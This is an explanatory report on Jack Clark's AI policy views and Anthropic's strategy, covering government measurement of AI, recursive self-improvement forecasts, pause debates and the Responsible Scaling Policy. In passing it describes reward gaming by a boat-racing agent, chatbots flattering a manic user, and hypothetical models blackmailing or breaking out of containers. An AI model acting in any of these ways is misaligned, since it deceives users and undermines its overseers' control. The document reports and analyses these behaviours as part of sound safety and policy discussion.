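# Jack Clark's public positions and policy strategy at Anthropic

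## Jack Clark's role at Anthropic and the policy ideas he brought to it

Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude AI models, and ran its public policy from its early years until 11 March 2026. Since then he has been its Head of Public Benefit and has led the Anthropic Institute, a research body inside the company that studies and reports on AI's effects on society. He also writes Import AI, a newsletter about AI research with more than 100,000 weekly readers, according to *Commissioner — Jack Clark*, a biography from the ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency. The newsletter is the best place to find Clark's own views, rather than those of the company or its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

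Clark has argued for a strategy with three parts. Anthropic builds frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) to study them and to influence how others build them. It binds itself with the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a published, voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. It also tries to persuade governments to write rules that apply to its competitors as well. All three parts need people outside the companies who can tell what the models are able to do, and Clark's oldest policy idea concerns this need.

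### Journalism, OpenAI and GPT-2

Clark started as a technology journalist, covering supercomputers and neural networks for outlets including The Register and Bloomberg. In 2016 he left journalism to join OpenAI, then a fairly obscure research laboratory. "AI is more important than anything else," he wrote in a private message that August. The message came up ten years later on a podcast, transcribed in *Anthropic's Co-Founder and Top Economist on Doing Research at the AI Frontier* (thetranscriptdesk, 2026). At OpenAI he worked on strategy and communications and ended as policy director, before leaving in 2020 to help found Anthropic.

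GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in 2019, shaped Clark's views on policy more than any other episode of those years. It could write coherent and sometimes entertaining text, which was new, but scaling excited its makers more. A model becomes more capable, along fairly regular curves, as its developers give it more computing power, data and parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). OpenAI had trained versions of GPT-2 from 120 million parameters up to 1.5 billion, and the larger versions were much more capable. Clark (2024) recalled in *Import AI 375* that he and his colleagues therefore saw in GPT-2 all the successors that more scaling would produce.

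Scaling has since come to include the computing power a model uses while it works on an answer. In late 2024, when the press was reporting that scaling was hitting a wall, Clark conceded that larger models were gaining less on hard tests than their predecessors had. But in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, Clark wrote that developers could now also increase the computing power used at this stage, and that doing so had, if anything, made the scaling curve steeper.

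OpenAI's staff handled GPT-2 unusually because they expected so much of its successors. They published a blog post that listed good uses and bad ones (misleading news articles, impersonation, automated spam and phishing), and at first they released only part of the technology. Critics saw this as marketing or a breach of academic norms. OpenAI also recommended in the post that governments monitor the spread and social impact of AI more systematically and "measure the progression in the capabilities of such systems", a recommendation Clark later admitted he had forgotten.

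### What governments should measure

Two years later, Clark, by then at Anthropic, published a full version of the idea with Jess Whittlestone of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), they observed that AI kept taking governments by surprise. Companies had rolled out facial recognition and recommendation systems before officials understood them, and officials learned about AI mostly by consulting experts now and then, which is slow. Governments already use inflation figures to manage the economy and traffic counts to plan roads. AI research produces plenty of numbers too, but nobody in government was collecting them systematically.

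The two authors defined measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty, and monitoring as doing this continually over time. They used facial recognition to show why they wanted both. In 2018 the Gender Shades research project found that commercial vision systems from IBM, Microsoft and three other companies worked better for some genders and skin types than for others, and IBM updated its systems in response. The next year NIST, the American standards agency, tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found significant demographic disparities. These were occasional audits. If a government ran such tests continually, it would know at any moment which systems fell short of a standard, and companies would have a constant reason to fix theirs before the next result.

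Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to own the core of this work. Universities and contractors could help, but officials should set the questions and keep the data, partly because the work would create a group of public servants who understand the technology. They suggested starting with small pilots, such as a competition to find vulnerabilities in widely used vision systems, or a tally of who controls the talent, data and computing power that AI progress depends on. They predicted that if governments did none of this, policymakers would face nasty surprises and pass hurried, badly informed laws, and the private sector would most likely fund its own measurement schemes, serving "narrow commercial interests rather than broad, civic interests".

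A footnote in the 2021 plan limited officials to testing what any ordinary customer could buy, without seeking privileged access to a company's internal information. This made the proposal modest and hard to object to. It also meant that a government following it would learn very little about models a company had built but not released, which are now the source of much of the worry. *The Closing Window* (2026) takes a far more alarmed view of AI. It calls for mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles, plus protection for whistleblowers, arguing that a company could otherwise train a catastrophically dangerous model without officials knowing it existed. It also concedes that benchmarks often miss important abilities, which is awkward for the 2021 plan too, since Whittlestone and Clark relied heavily on measures researchers already had.

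### Second thoughts in 2024

In June 2024, while running Anthropic's policy work, Clark revisited the GPT-2 affair in a newsletter essay, "GPT2, Five Years On". In much of it, he argues against people on his own side of the debate.

Clark found that all the misuses OpenAI had predicted did occur, but mostly with much better systems that arrived much later, and so far with less effect than he and his colleagues had feared. Probably the most disruptive use was one they had not listed, which was producing low-grade text to make money online. He attributed part of the error to OpenAI's staff asking what an evil OpenAI would do with the model. Hardly any organisation has comparable skill, so large-scale misuse did not happen until simple tools like ChatGPT were available. They had also run too few experiments. They compared synthetic news articles with real ones, but ran no similar experiment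 to support their warning about impersonation.

Clark suspects that the cautious release backfired by spurring other groups to build and publish comparable models to prove OpenAI wrong, though there is no way to test this. He also argues against the staged release on the grounds of falling costs, writing that "You cannot control a technology which gets more than a hundred times cheaper" in half a decade. A public estimate put the cost of training GPT-2 at about $50,000 in 2019, and he estimated that it had fallen to roughly $250 by 2024. He doubled both figures to be safe.

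That seems right about any fixed level of ability, but its implications for frontier models are less clear. These are by definition the newest and best models, and Clark says in the same essay that very few organisations can build them. A rule that applies only to frontier models covers few companies at any one time, but it cannot keep older frontier capabilities from everyone else for long.

The essay's best-known line is "Policy is a ratchet". Clark argued that governments rarely return power once they have it, so whatever power they receive today is the least they will hold in future. He therefore increasingly disagreed with proposals to license the development of AI systems, make it harder to release large open-source models, halt development worldwide for some period, and create new bureaucracies that put compliance barriers in front of deployment. His cautionary example was the US Nuclear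 Regulatory Commission, which appeared to have discouraged reactor construction. He also thought that people who assign a very high probability to AI destroying humanity tend to feel that this justifies anything, and so fail to see how unreasonable they sound to others or how much organised opposition they create.

Clark still felt sure of a forgotten recommendation from 2019, that governments should track AI capabilities. He had come to prefer a couple of ideas that would be good in any future to a confident bet on one future. If people disagree about AI policy largely because they disagree about how fast the technology is moving, the better facts from tracking it should help whoever turns out to be right.

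Measurement may not be exempt from the ratchet. Whittlestone and Clark listed checking compliance with regulation among its uses, and they expected it to help governments regulate faster. A public body that measures AI would also have a budget, staff and some interest in growing. Clark could reply that measuring forbids nothing by itself, and that early information lets governments intervene with a lighter touch, as he and Whittlestone also hoped in their 2021 paper. The difference between measurement and the ideas he rejected is therefore probably one of degree, though a fairly large one.

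Clark was still open to regulation in the essay. He wrote that if scaling continued as he expected, "it may be necessary to take significant regulatory actions", and he doubted that anyone had properly calculated the cost of doing so. In a later issue, he explained that he deliberately shows his uncertainty in public, partly in reaction to what he sees as overconfident statements by many people in AI policy.

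### The Anthropic Institute and the change of roles in 2026

On 11 March 2026 Anthropic announced the Institute and put three existing research teams into it. The Frontier Red Team stress-tests models to find the limits of their abilities. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks* (2026) describes one project in which the team had Claude search the Firefox browser's code for vulnerabilities, then tested whether it could work out how to exploit them. Societal Impacts studies how people use AI, and Economic Research tracks AI's effect on jobs and the wider economy. The company also announced new efforts on forecasting AI progress and on AI and the legal system. Its new hires included the economist Anton Korinek and Matt Botvinick, a former research director at Google DeepMind, who leads the work on AI and the rule of law.

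Anthropic argues that the Institute has access to information that only the builders of frontier systems have, and that it will report candidly on what it learns. This partly fills the gap left by the 2021 footnote. But it is also fairly close to what Whittlestone and Clark had predicted with some dismay, which was a company paying for the measurement that governments had not built. Whether the Institute serves civic or commercial interests will depend on what it publishes when the findings are bad for Anthropic. In the Institute's research agenda, Anthropic promised that the Institute's work would shape company decisions, including how the company releases its technology. It also promised that the work would feed into the deliberations of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company and elect a majority of its board.

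One of the Institute's subjects is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor without human help. The idea goes back at least to I. J. Good in 1965, as *RSI Is the New AGI* recounts. People use the term loosely, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) applies it to early signs that AI is speeding up AI research, which Anthropic reported in the agenda. Clark means a system that trains a more powerful successor with no human involved. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* gives his odds of this as roughly 60 per cent by the end of 2028 and 30 per cent by 2027.

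Clark attached dates to these forecasts, although he wrote in 2024 that people in his position have a poor record on dates. Odds of 60 per cent leave plenty of room for being wrong. His aim for the forecast was also modest, at least in June 2026, when he told Axios that the best course was to "socialize the concept" and give people, including lawmakers, a sense of what was coming. Warning people does little harm if the date slips, whereas a licensing regime built on the same date would be hard to undo. Some outsiders still heard a sales pitch in the forecast. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick, who found "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs" in Anthropic's framing.

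Sarah Heck, previously the company's head of external affairs, took over Clark's old job and became Head of Public Policy. Her team argues for the company's positions, while the Institute does research. Anthropic listed the team's subjects as model safety and transparency, protection for electricity customers, infrastructure investment, export controls and democratic leadership in AI. An export control is a government restriction on selling a product or technology to foreign buyers. The best-known case in AI is the American controls on advanced chips for China, but in 2026 Anthropic became subject to a restriction itself. Dastin (2026) reported in *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy* that the Trump administration had temporarily banned the company from selling its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to foreigners.

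On 4 August 2026 Anthropic named Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court and former president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, as its first Chief Global Affairs Officer. According to Anthropic, Cuéllar leads its work on policy, international engagement and government relations, and reports to its president, Daniela Amodei. Clark therefore now speaks about AI policy as a co-founder and head of a research institute, and is no longer in charge of Anthropic's dealings with governments.

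### Public benefit and private stake

The words "public benefit" in Clark's title match the company's legal form. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which under Delaware law must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, gives that purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

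In practice, public benefit corporation status permits more than it requires. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the example of Twitter, whose directors had a duty to accept Elon Musk's very high offer whatever they thought of him as an owner. A public benefit corporation could have weighed other factors. But Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society, according to experts in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). Sarah Kreps of Cornell thought the real test would come when public benefit becomes costly.

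Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO* that after the company listed on 19 November 2026, Clark and the other six co-founders each held a stake of between 237 and 241 million shares, worth about $20 billion at the next day's price. Quiroz-Gutierrez also reports that Clark has pledged 80 per cent of his equity to philanthropy, though the pledge is not legally binding.

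## Why Clark says a safety-minded company should build frontier AI

Clark has made his case for building frontier models across speeches, newsletters and interviews. His argument is roughly that if a safety-minded company stayed out, somebody else would lead and much the same powerful AI would arrive anyway. He also argues that the people who build the technology see its abilities and faults before anyone else does, so a company that takes the dangers seriously can warn the public. Such a company can also, in his view, show its competitors that careful development is good business.

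This argument starts from the fact that private companies already build AI, and Clark has said less about whether they should. Thompson (2026) pressed him on this in March in *What Is Anthropic Thinking?* Amodei had likened exporting advanced chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, so Thompson asked why the United States should let private firms build AI for profit when it does not let them build nuclear weapons. Clark answered that AI is like a factory producing "cars, micro scooters, animals, and nuclear weapons all at the same time", and that the company's job is to work out with government which products must never leave the factory. His example was Anthropic's years of work with the National Nuclear Security Administration, a US government agency, testing what AI understood about nuclear technology. This is a sensible account of how a private laboratory should behave,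 but it does not really explain why private companies should be the ones building AI.

### Optimism and fear in the October 2025 essay

In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, a speech he gave at a conference in Berkeley and then published in his newsletter, Clark (2025) explains why he expects powerful AI. He compares humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom, turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair. With AI, though, Clark says we turn on the light and find "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine".

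Clark had two reasons for the word "creature". First, developers grow these systems more than they design them. They set the starting conditions, add data and computing power, and get something too complex for anyone to have planned. Second, as the systems get larger, they behave more as if they know what they are. Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released the month before, showed a jump in this "situational awareness". Clark later added that his argument does not depend on whether AI is sentient. The behaviour would worry him just as much if the model were only imitating a person, because nobody can fully explain or predict it. That makes "creature" a slightly unlucky choice, since it suggests an inner life that his argument does not require. "Unpredictable system" would have been less vivid but would have supported the same policies.

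Clark uses "technology optimist" to mean someone who thinks that very powerful AI is possible and may arrive soon. He says he came to this view reluctantly, after a decade of watching AI gain new abilities as developers used more computing power. He is also hopeful about alignment, the work of getting AI systems to act as people intend. He forecast that the technology would keep improving "as long as we give it the resources it needs". The frontier laboratories had spent tens of billions of dollars on training infrastructure that year, and he expected them to spend hundreds of billions the next. Anthropic's own spending therefore helps bring about progress that Clark presents as more or less inevitable.

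Other companies would probably spend a great deal on frontier AI even without Anthropic. On the Odd Lots podcast in June 2026, Clark said that Anthropic's models "aren't special" and that other companies would surely produce similar ones, according to thetranscriptdesk's transcript. He estimated that China was six to twelve months behind, leaning towards twelve. This is good evidence that powerful AI will arrive whatever Anthropic does, but much weaker evidence about when it will arrive.

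Clark illustrated his fear with a program that learned to play a boat-racing video game by trial and error. He and Amodei, then both at OpenAI, described it in a December 2016 post. Its designers wanted it to finish the race, but rewarded it for its score. The program found a spot where it could hit a high-score barrel, turn hard, bounce off some walls, catch fire and hit the barrel again. It repeated this endlessly and never finished the race. The program had not malfunctioned, since it was maximising what its designers had rewarded.

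Clark thinks a chatbot trained to score well on "helpfulness" has the same problem. He described a friend who, during manic episodes, announces plans such as moving to Antarctica. Clark tells him to sleep on it and call the next day, but a chatbot may tell him he is absolutely right. Clark was also afraid because models had begun to write parts of the code used to build later models. He thought a system with growing awareness of itself might one day have its own ideas about how its successor should work. He said this was not happening yet, but that he could not rule it out.

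Clark ended the speech with a request to the public. He said people who worry about jobs should force AI companies to share economic data, and those who worry about children's mental health should force them to monitor for harm and report it. On misaligned systems, he said: "Force us to publish details on this." The word "force" means that Clark was not asking anyone to rely on the companies' goodwill, including Anthropic's. The essay also led David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, to accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, the shaping of rules for its own advantage over competitors.

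### What the builders can see

Clark's most detailed attempt to share what a laboratory knows is Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which he wrote with his colleague Marina Favaro and published on 4 June 2026. They used internal data to examine how much Claude was already speeding up Anthropic's work.

By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Favaro and Clark call this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it counts lines of code without accounting for their quality. When they polled 130 research staff in March, the median answer was that Claude let people produce about four times as much. Favaro and Clark thought this was probably somewhat high too, and cited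 research showing that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

Building a model involves deciding which experiments are worth running, as well as writing code. To test how well Claude makes such decisions, Favaro and Clark found 129 moments in real research sessions when a human researcher had taken a wrong turn. They showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the human's step or the model's was better. Anthropic's best model of November 2025 did better than the human 51 per cent of the time. By April 2026 the figure was 64 per cent.

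The human had gone wrong in all 129 cases, which made it easier for the model to do better. In a footnote, Favaro and Clark report the same test on 127 moments when the human had chosen well. The judge preferred the models' suggestions in only about 20 per cent of those. Neither set is a random sample of research decisions, so averaging the two figures would tell us little. The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is more useful, because it suggests that Claude was getting better at seeing how to recover when research goes wrong, but not that it had better judgement than Anthropic's researchers.

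Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, was less impressed by the evidence overall. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, he said that the code figures showed a helpful technology rather than "a great leap". Favaro and Clark expected AI development to become largely automated while humans kept choosing the research directions. They considered full recursive self-improvement a plausible further step, but did not claim that the leap had already happened.

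Clark's estimate of a 60 per cent or greater chance of that step by the end of 2028 comes from *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter essay he had published a month earlier. In it he pointed to SWE-Bench, a test of how well models fix real software problems, where the best score had risen from about 2 per cent in late 2023 to 93.9 per cent. He also cited estimates by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, of the length of tasks that models could complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. That length had risen from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in 2026.

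Clark's forecast depends on how much AI research needs original ideas. He thinks the field mostly advances by scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which is work that models do well. But in May he thought that some creativity was still necessary and that AI had not yet shown it in a transformative way, so his odds for 2027 were only half as high. If the forecast has not come true by the end of 2028, he wrote, there is probably some fundamental deficiency in today's methods.

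Clark also used simple arithmetic to show why this would be dangerous. If a method of aligning AI works 99.9 per cent of the time and each system uses it to align the next, the chance that it has worked every time is about 95 per cent after 50 generations and about 61 per cent after 500. The calculation assumes that nobody catches and repairs errors along the way, so it is more a warning about what happens without checks than a prediction.

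Clark said he had based the forecast primarily on public information, which slightly weakens his claim that builders see things first, because an outsider who read the same papers could have reached the same number. But nobody outside Anthropic could have counted how much of its code Claude was writing or replayed its researchers' wrong turns. The builders' advantage seems real but narrower than Clark sometimes suggests, and it is greatest in judging how much AI is speeding up the laboratories themselves.

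Seeing a problem first is not much use if the people who see it have odd ideas about what counts as a problem. Joe Weisenthal, co-host of the Odd Lots podcast, asked whether San Francisco's AI researchers, with their unusual moral views, should be deciding what the public hears. Clark agreed that "you don't want only that class of people calling the shots". He said the law should eventually require disclosure, and the public and policymakers should have a say in what the companies must reveal.

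### Whether customers reward safety

A careful company can set an example only if it survives, and Clark believes the market will help it survive. "People tend to buy trust," he told Field in *Anthropic is launching a new think tank amid Pentagon blacklist fight*, adding that Anthropic had always seen safety as "not a cost center but a profit center". On Odd Lots he compared AI to cars, saying that some are fast, some are safe, and Tesla makes a lot of money selling cars that are both.

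Weisenthal was not so sure, and wondered what would happen if customers bought the fastest car from a firm that had made it faster by spending less on safety research. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, who was also on the programme, described a "race to the top" in which companies copy one another's good behaviour. But he admitted that he had not worked out the payoffs that would decide whether this happens.

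The car comparison holds for only some kinds of safety. Somebody who buys a car has to sit in it, and a business that buys an AI system similarly has good reason to pay for one that does not leak its data or delete its files. But if a model helps someone make a biological weapon, most of the victims will not be the model's customers, and a buyer has much less reason to pay extra to protect them. So the market probably rewards reliability well but offers little reward for preventing catastrophes. Clark seems to accept part of this, since he also wants third parties to test models for dangerous abilities before release.

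### Stopping alone and stopping together

Favaro and Clark argue that a single laboratory could pause development immediately, but that this "would change who the front-runner is" without giving the world the wider deliberation it needs. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made a similar argument in February, when the company dropped the RSP's pledge not to train a model unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures in advance. He said that stopping alone while competitors pressed ahead "wouldn't actually help anyone" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*).

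"Anyone" is too strong, because if the leading company stops, the frontier doesn't advance until the next company catches up. Clark's own remarks suggest that this would take months rather than years, but he also thinks recursive self-improvement may be less than three years away, so a delay of a few months might be useful. The better argument against a lone pause is that the company would also lose its influence and could hardly use it later.

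Clark also wants to keep building AI because he worries about losing its benefits. Asked on Odd Lots whether he gives a reasonable probability to misaligned AI killing everyone, he said "No—but there's a big 'but'", and added that the world needs to be able to slow down or pause. He said his main concern was that people would mishandle AI so badly that they lost most of its value, as he thinks happened with nuclear power. He also described the contest with China as one for a huge share of the future world economy. Someone whose main concern was extinction would weigh the same facts differently. *AISN #81* (Center for AI Safety, September 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, personally estimated the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent, though he judged current models to be low-risk.

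Clark supports a verifiable slowdown, in which several developers slow or pause and each can check that the others have done so. Favaro and Clark wrote that Anthropic expects it would join one if other developers at or near the frontier did too, but they did not promise that it would. The conditions are demanding, because well-resourced laboratories in several countries would have to stop on the same terms and agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

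Checking compliance would be very hard. Inspectors can count missile silos, but a training run is far easier to hide, and the chips and electricity it needs have plenty of innocent uses. Detecting cheating would be difficult, let alone proving that nobody has cheated. The reward for cheating is also enormous, since whoever carries on in secret could take the lead. Favaro and Clark cite the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as evidence that rivals can verify such agreements, but say that the methods and trust behind it took decades to build. The Council on Foreign Relations concluded that the history of arms control is an inadequate model for AI.

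Clark put the idea more simply in a round of interviews that month, telling BBC Newsnight that the AI industry "has a gas pedal, but it doesn't have a brake pedal". MyJoyOnline, which republished the BBC's report, noted that he did not explain how to build one. According to the same report, Anthropic had that week welcomed an executive order from President Trump that left government safety testing voluntary.

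He has also given more than one reason for a pause. In The Interview's *Jack Clark, Anthropic co-founder* (2026), he imagined the world pausing AI research to "absorb the societal changes" while still getting the benefits in biology and medicine. On Odd Lots, he imagined a pause prompted by the models themselves, for instance if each new one showed a hundredfold increase in behaviour such as blackmail or breaking out of its container. A treaty would have to treat these two reasons separately. Laboratory tests could detect the bad behaviour, but it is much harder to say what measurement would show that society has had enough change for now.

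Other laboratories have since moved some way towards the idea. In late July, staff of rival companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. The signatories included Amodei, several other Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist (Fortune, 2026). In September, Clark described slowing AI as a "collective action problem" in an NPR interview (Inskeep and Al-Waheidi, 2026). In such a problem, everyone might be better off if all of them slowed down, but nobody wants to slow down alone.

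On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that a company should have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web described the plan in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Altman and Brockman suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Four days later, Kaplan published Anthropic's perplexity figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to collaborate, but he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Both companies were by then discussing limits in public but had not settled what to measure, and Clark's interest in AI policy began with that question.

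### Marketing, racing and resignations

Many people suspect that the warnings are advertising. Nolan observed that Anthropic published *When AI builds itself* the week after filing confidentially for its stock market listing, and not long after reaching a valuation of $965 billion. Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not believe the paper was "a genuine call to slow down". Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, wrote that the big AI companies were all jumping on a "hype train".

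Clark told Newsnight that he was not trying to improve Anthropic's reputation with paying customers, and only wanted to tell people what was happening inside AI companies. His longer answer to Thompson was that technology firms had lost the public's trust by promising that social media would do only good. But in March he had told Field that safety research helps businesses trust Anthropic and is good for profits. Both can be true, since an honest warning may also attract customers. An outsider therefore cannot learn much about Anthropic's motives from the fact that it issues warnings.

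On balance, Clark seems to believe what he says, and it also suits the company. A pure advertisement would probably have left out the 20 per cent result, although Favaro and Clark did put it in a footnote. Clark is also less alarming than he could be. When Thompson asked about Amodei's prediction that AI could destroy half of entry-level white-collar jobs, Clark said he disagreed because society could choose otherwise and employment changes slowly.

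Even if Clark is sincere, Anthropic may be making the race faster. According to Thompson, its annual revenue rate rose from $9 billion in December 2025 to over $20 billion in March 2026, which gives competitors a strong reason to hurry. Favaro and Clark's data also show the company using Claude to speed up its research. Clark usually replies that studying the technology is a "fundamental duty" and that others would build it anyway, but neither point answers the objection about speed. He would need to show that what the world learns from Anthropic is worth more than the time it loses to a faster race, and he has not tried to estimate either.

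The argument also risks excusing every AI developer. OpenAI or a Chinese laboratory could equally say that AI is coming anyway, that builders learn the most and that stopping alone is pointless. To distinguish its case, Anthropic has to point to what it does differently at the frontier. In April 2026 it withheld its Mythos model from general release because the model was too good at finding software vulnerabilities, and it has lobbied for laws that would make it publish its test results. A company that was simply racing its rivals might well have done neither, but it might also have dropped a pledge to stop once the pledge became inconvenient, as Anthropic did in February.

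The hardest objection for Clark came from inside the company. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned publicly, writing that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Coxon thought the safety work was inadequate to the competitive pressure around it, though he did not call it fake, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. His objection is difficult to dismiss as marketing, because he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left before any of his equity vested and had nothing more to gain from Anthropic's valuation.

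Coxon shares much of Clark's fear but draws the opposite conclusion. Clark gave his NPR interview a week later, and a collective action problem fairly describes the pressure Coxon complained about. It explains why a company full of worried people keeps going, but it does not make the work safer. PBS reported that Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". KLCC (2026) reported that outside researchers were not convinced by such assurances from the AI companies.

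In October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, went further in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, urging safety-minded staff to quit. Clark's argument implies that they should stay, since a laboratory without them would be worse at noticing trouble and less likely to report it. Whether they should stay may depend on the job. Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, so his work made the models more capable. Somebody who tests models for dangerous abilities has a much better reason to stay.

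## The Responsible Scaling Policy as a model for governing AI

Testing a model for dangerous abilities does little good unless somebody has decided what to do when the tests find one. Anthropic wrote the RSP to make that decision before it had a finished model and customers waiting for it. The policy used if-then commitments, which are promises to have specific safeguards in place if a model shows a specific dangerous ability. Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's 2026 rewrite, recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that in 2023 he worked with METR, an organization outside Anthropic, to develop and pitch the idea.

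### How the policy worked until early 2026

Anthropic (2023) modelled the first version of the policy loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs. Each AI Safety Level (ASL) is a set of safeguards, which get stricter as models become more dangerous. ASL-1 was for systems that obviously could not cause a catastrophe, such as a chess program, and ASL-2 was for the chatbots of the day. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and operate without human help. Anthropic defined a catastrophe as something like thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, caused directly by a model.

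Anthropic promised to pause scaling or "delay the deployment of new models" if its ability to build models outpaced its ability to protect them. It added in a footnote that dangerous models at other companies would not make it acceptable for Anthropic to have one. The company left ASL-4 undefined for the time being, and admitted that this was a bit like "building the airplane while flying it".

The case of biological weapons shows how the steps fitted together. In 2023 Anthropic judged that Claude 2 sometimes gave relevant information that was hard to find elsewhere, but too unreliably to be of much use, so ASL-2 was enough. By May 2025, under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), staff tested a new model fully if it had four times the effective computing power of the last fully tested model, or if six months of improvements in training had accumulated since then. They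 then asked whether the new model could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a biological weapon and use it. If they could not show that the model fell well short of this threshold, the company had to act as though the model had crossed it.

A model that crossed the threshold needed ASL-3 safeguards, which had to withstand persistent attempts at misuse and stop criminals and other non-state attackers from stealing the model's weights (its trained parameters). Staff also had to check that the model could not substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme, a capability that Anthropic expected would require ASL-4. If the ASL-3 safeguards were late, the company had to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime or hold the model back.

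Claude Opus 4 reached this point in May 2025, and Anthropic activated ASL-3 for it. The company could no longer rule out that the model could help an amateur build a weapon, though it had not confirmed this. The main new protection was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that read users' requests and Claude's answers and block dangerous content. In plans published the previous October, Anthropic (2026) described classifiers that would check an answer while Claude was still writing it, with slower monitoring afterwards to catch what they missed.

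This is the best evidence that the policy worked. Anthropic (2026) credits the RSP with pushing it to build better classifiers, which is plausible, since people have a strong reason to finish a safeguard when a launch depends on it. The company also says it met ASL-3 at reasonable cost. So the episode shows that an if-then commitment can make a company do something difficult but affordable. We can't infer from it what happens when the safeguard is very expensive, or when nobody knows how to build it.

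### A policy for others to copy

Anthropic wanted the RSP to be "exportable", meaning that other companies could copy it and regulators could learn from it. It called the policy a "proof of concept". If one frontier company could test for dangers and still sell its models, rivals would have fewer excuses for not doing the same, and lawmakers could build on a policy that at least one company had already tried.

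When a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic planned to add its own safeguards and then show the evidence to governments and competitors, hoping they would act too. It expected some of the later safeguards, such as protection against misuse by states, to be difficult or impossible for one company to achieve alone. It hoped that by then the danger would be obvious and governments would help. The RSP therefore depended from the start on the persuasion that Clark's policy team was doing.

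Clark seems to have said little in public about the RSP, so the case for it as a way of governing AI comes mostly from Anthropic. He came closest to discussing it in *Questions for the Record* (Clark, 2025), his written answers to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, dated 10 September 2025. He complained there that the Chinese developer DeepSeek, unlike the major American laboratories, "has not published a policy that would require them to test" its models for worrying abilities. He did not name the RSP, but he treated having such a policy as one of the basics of responsible development.

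In the same answers, Clark reported a test of 24 expert-level questions about turning biological agents into weapons. A DeepSeek model refused 4 of them, while two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12, which is still only about half. Clark also told the committee that Anthropic had limited national security expertise compared with the government, and he asked Congress to strengthen the federal body that tests models. This is his old argument about measurement, and it points to a weakness in the RSP, under which Anthropic judged whether its own models had crossed a biological threshold.

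### Why Anthropic rewrote it

Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic gave three main reasons for the rewrite. The first was what it called a "zone of ambiguity", in which the evidence about a model's risk was too unclear to be of much use in persuading others to act. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests of knowledge, so Anthropic could not argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. The company had supported a long trial in a real laboratory to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

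Second, governments had moved slowly, and policymakers in Washington had come to care more about competitiveness and growth. Third, the strictest safeguards looked unachievable for a single company. Anthropic cited the research institute RAND, which had found that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers was not currently possible and would probably need help from the national security community. The company could have defined ASL-4 loosely enough to meet it easily, but said this would have defeated the purpose.

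All three reasons rested on the argument against stopping alone that Kaplan gave to TIME, as Futurism reported. Clark still ran public policy at the time, and seems to have left the explaining to Kaplan and Karnofsky. The second reason was partly about Clark's own field, since it meant, in effect, that persuasion had not yet produced the rules the RSP depended on.

### What the new version requires

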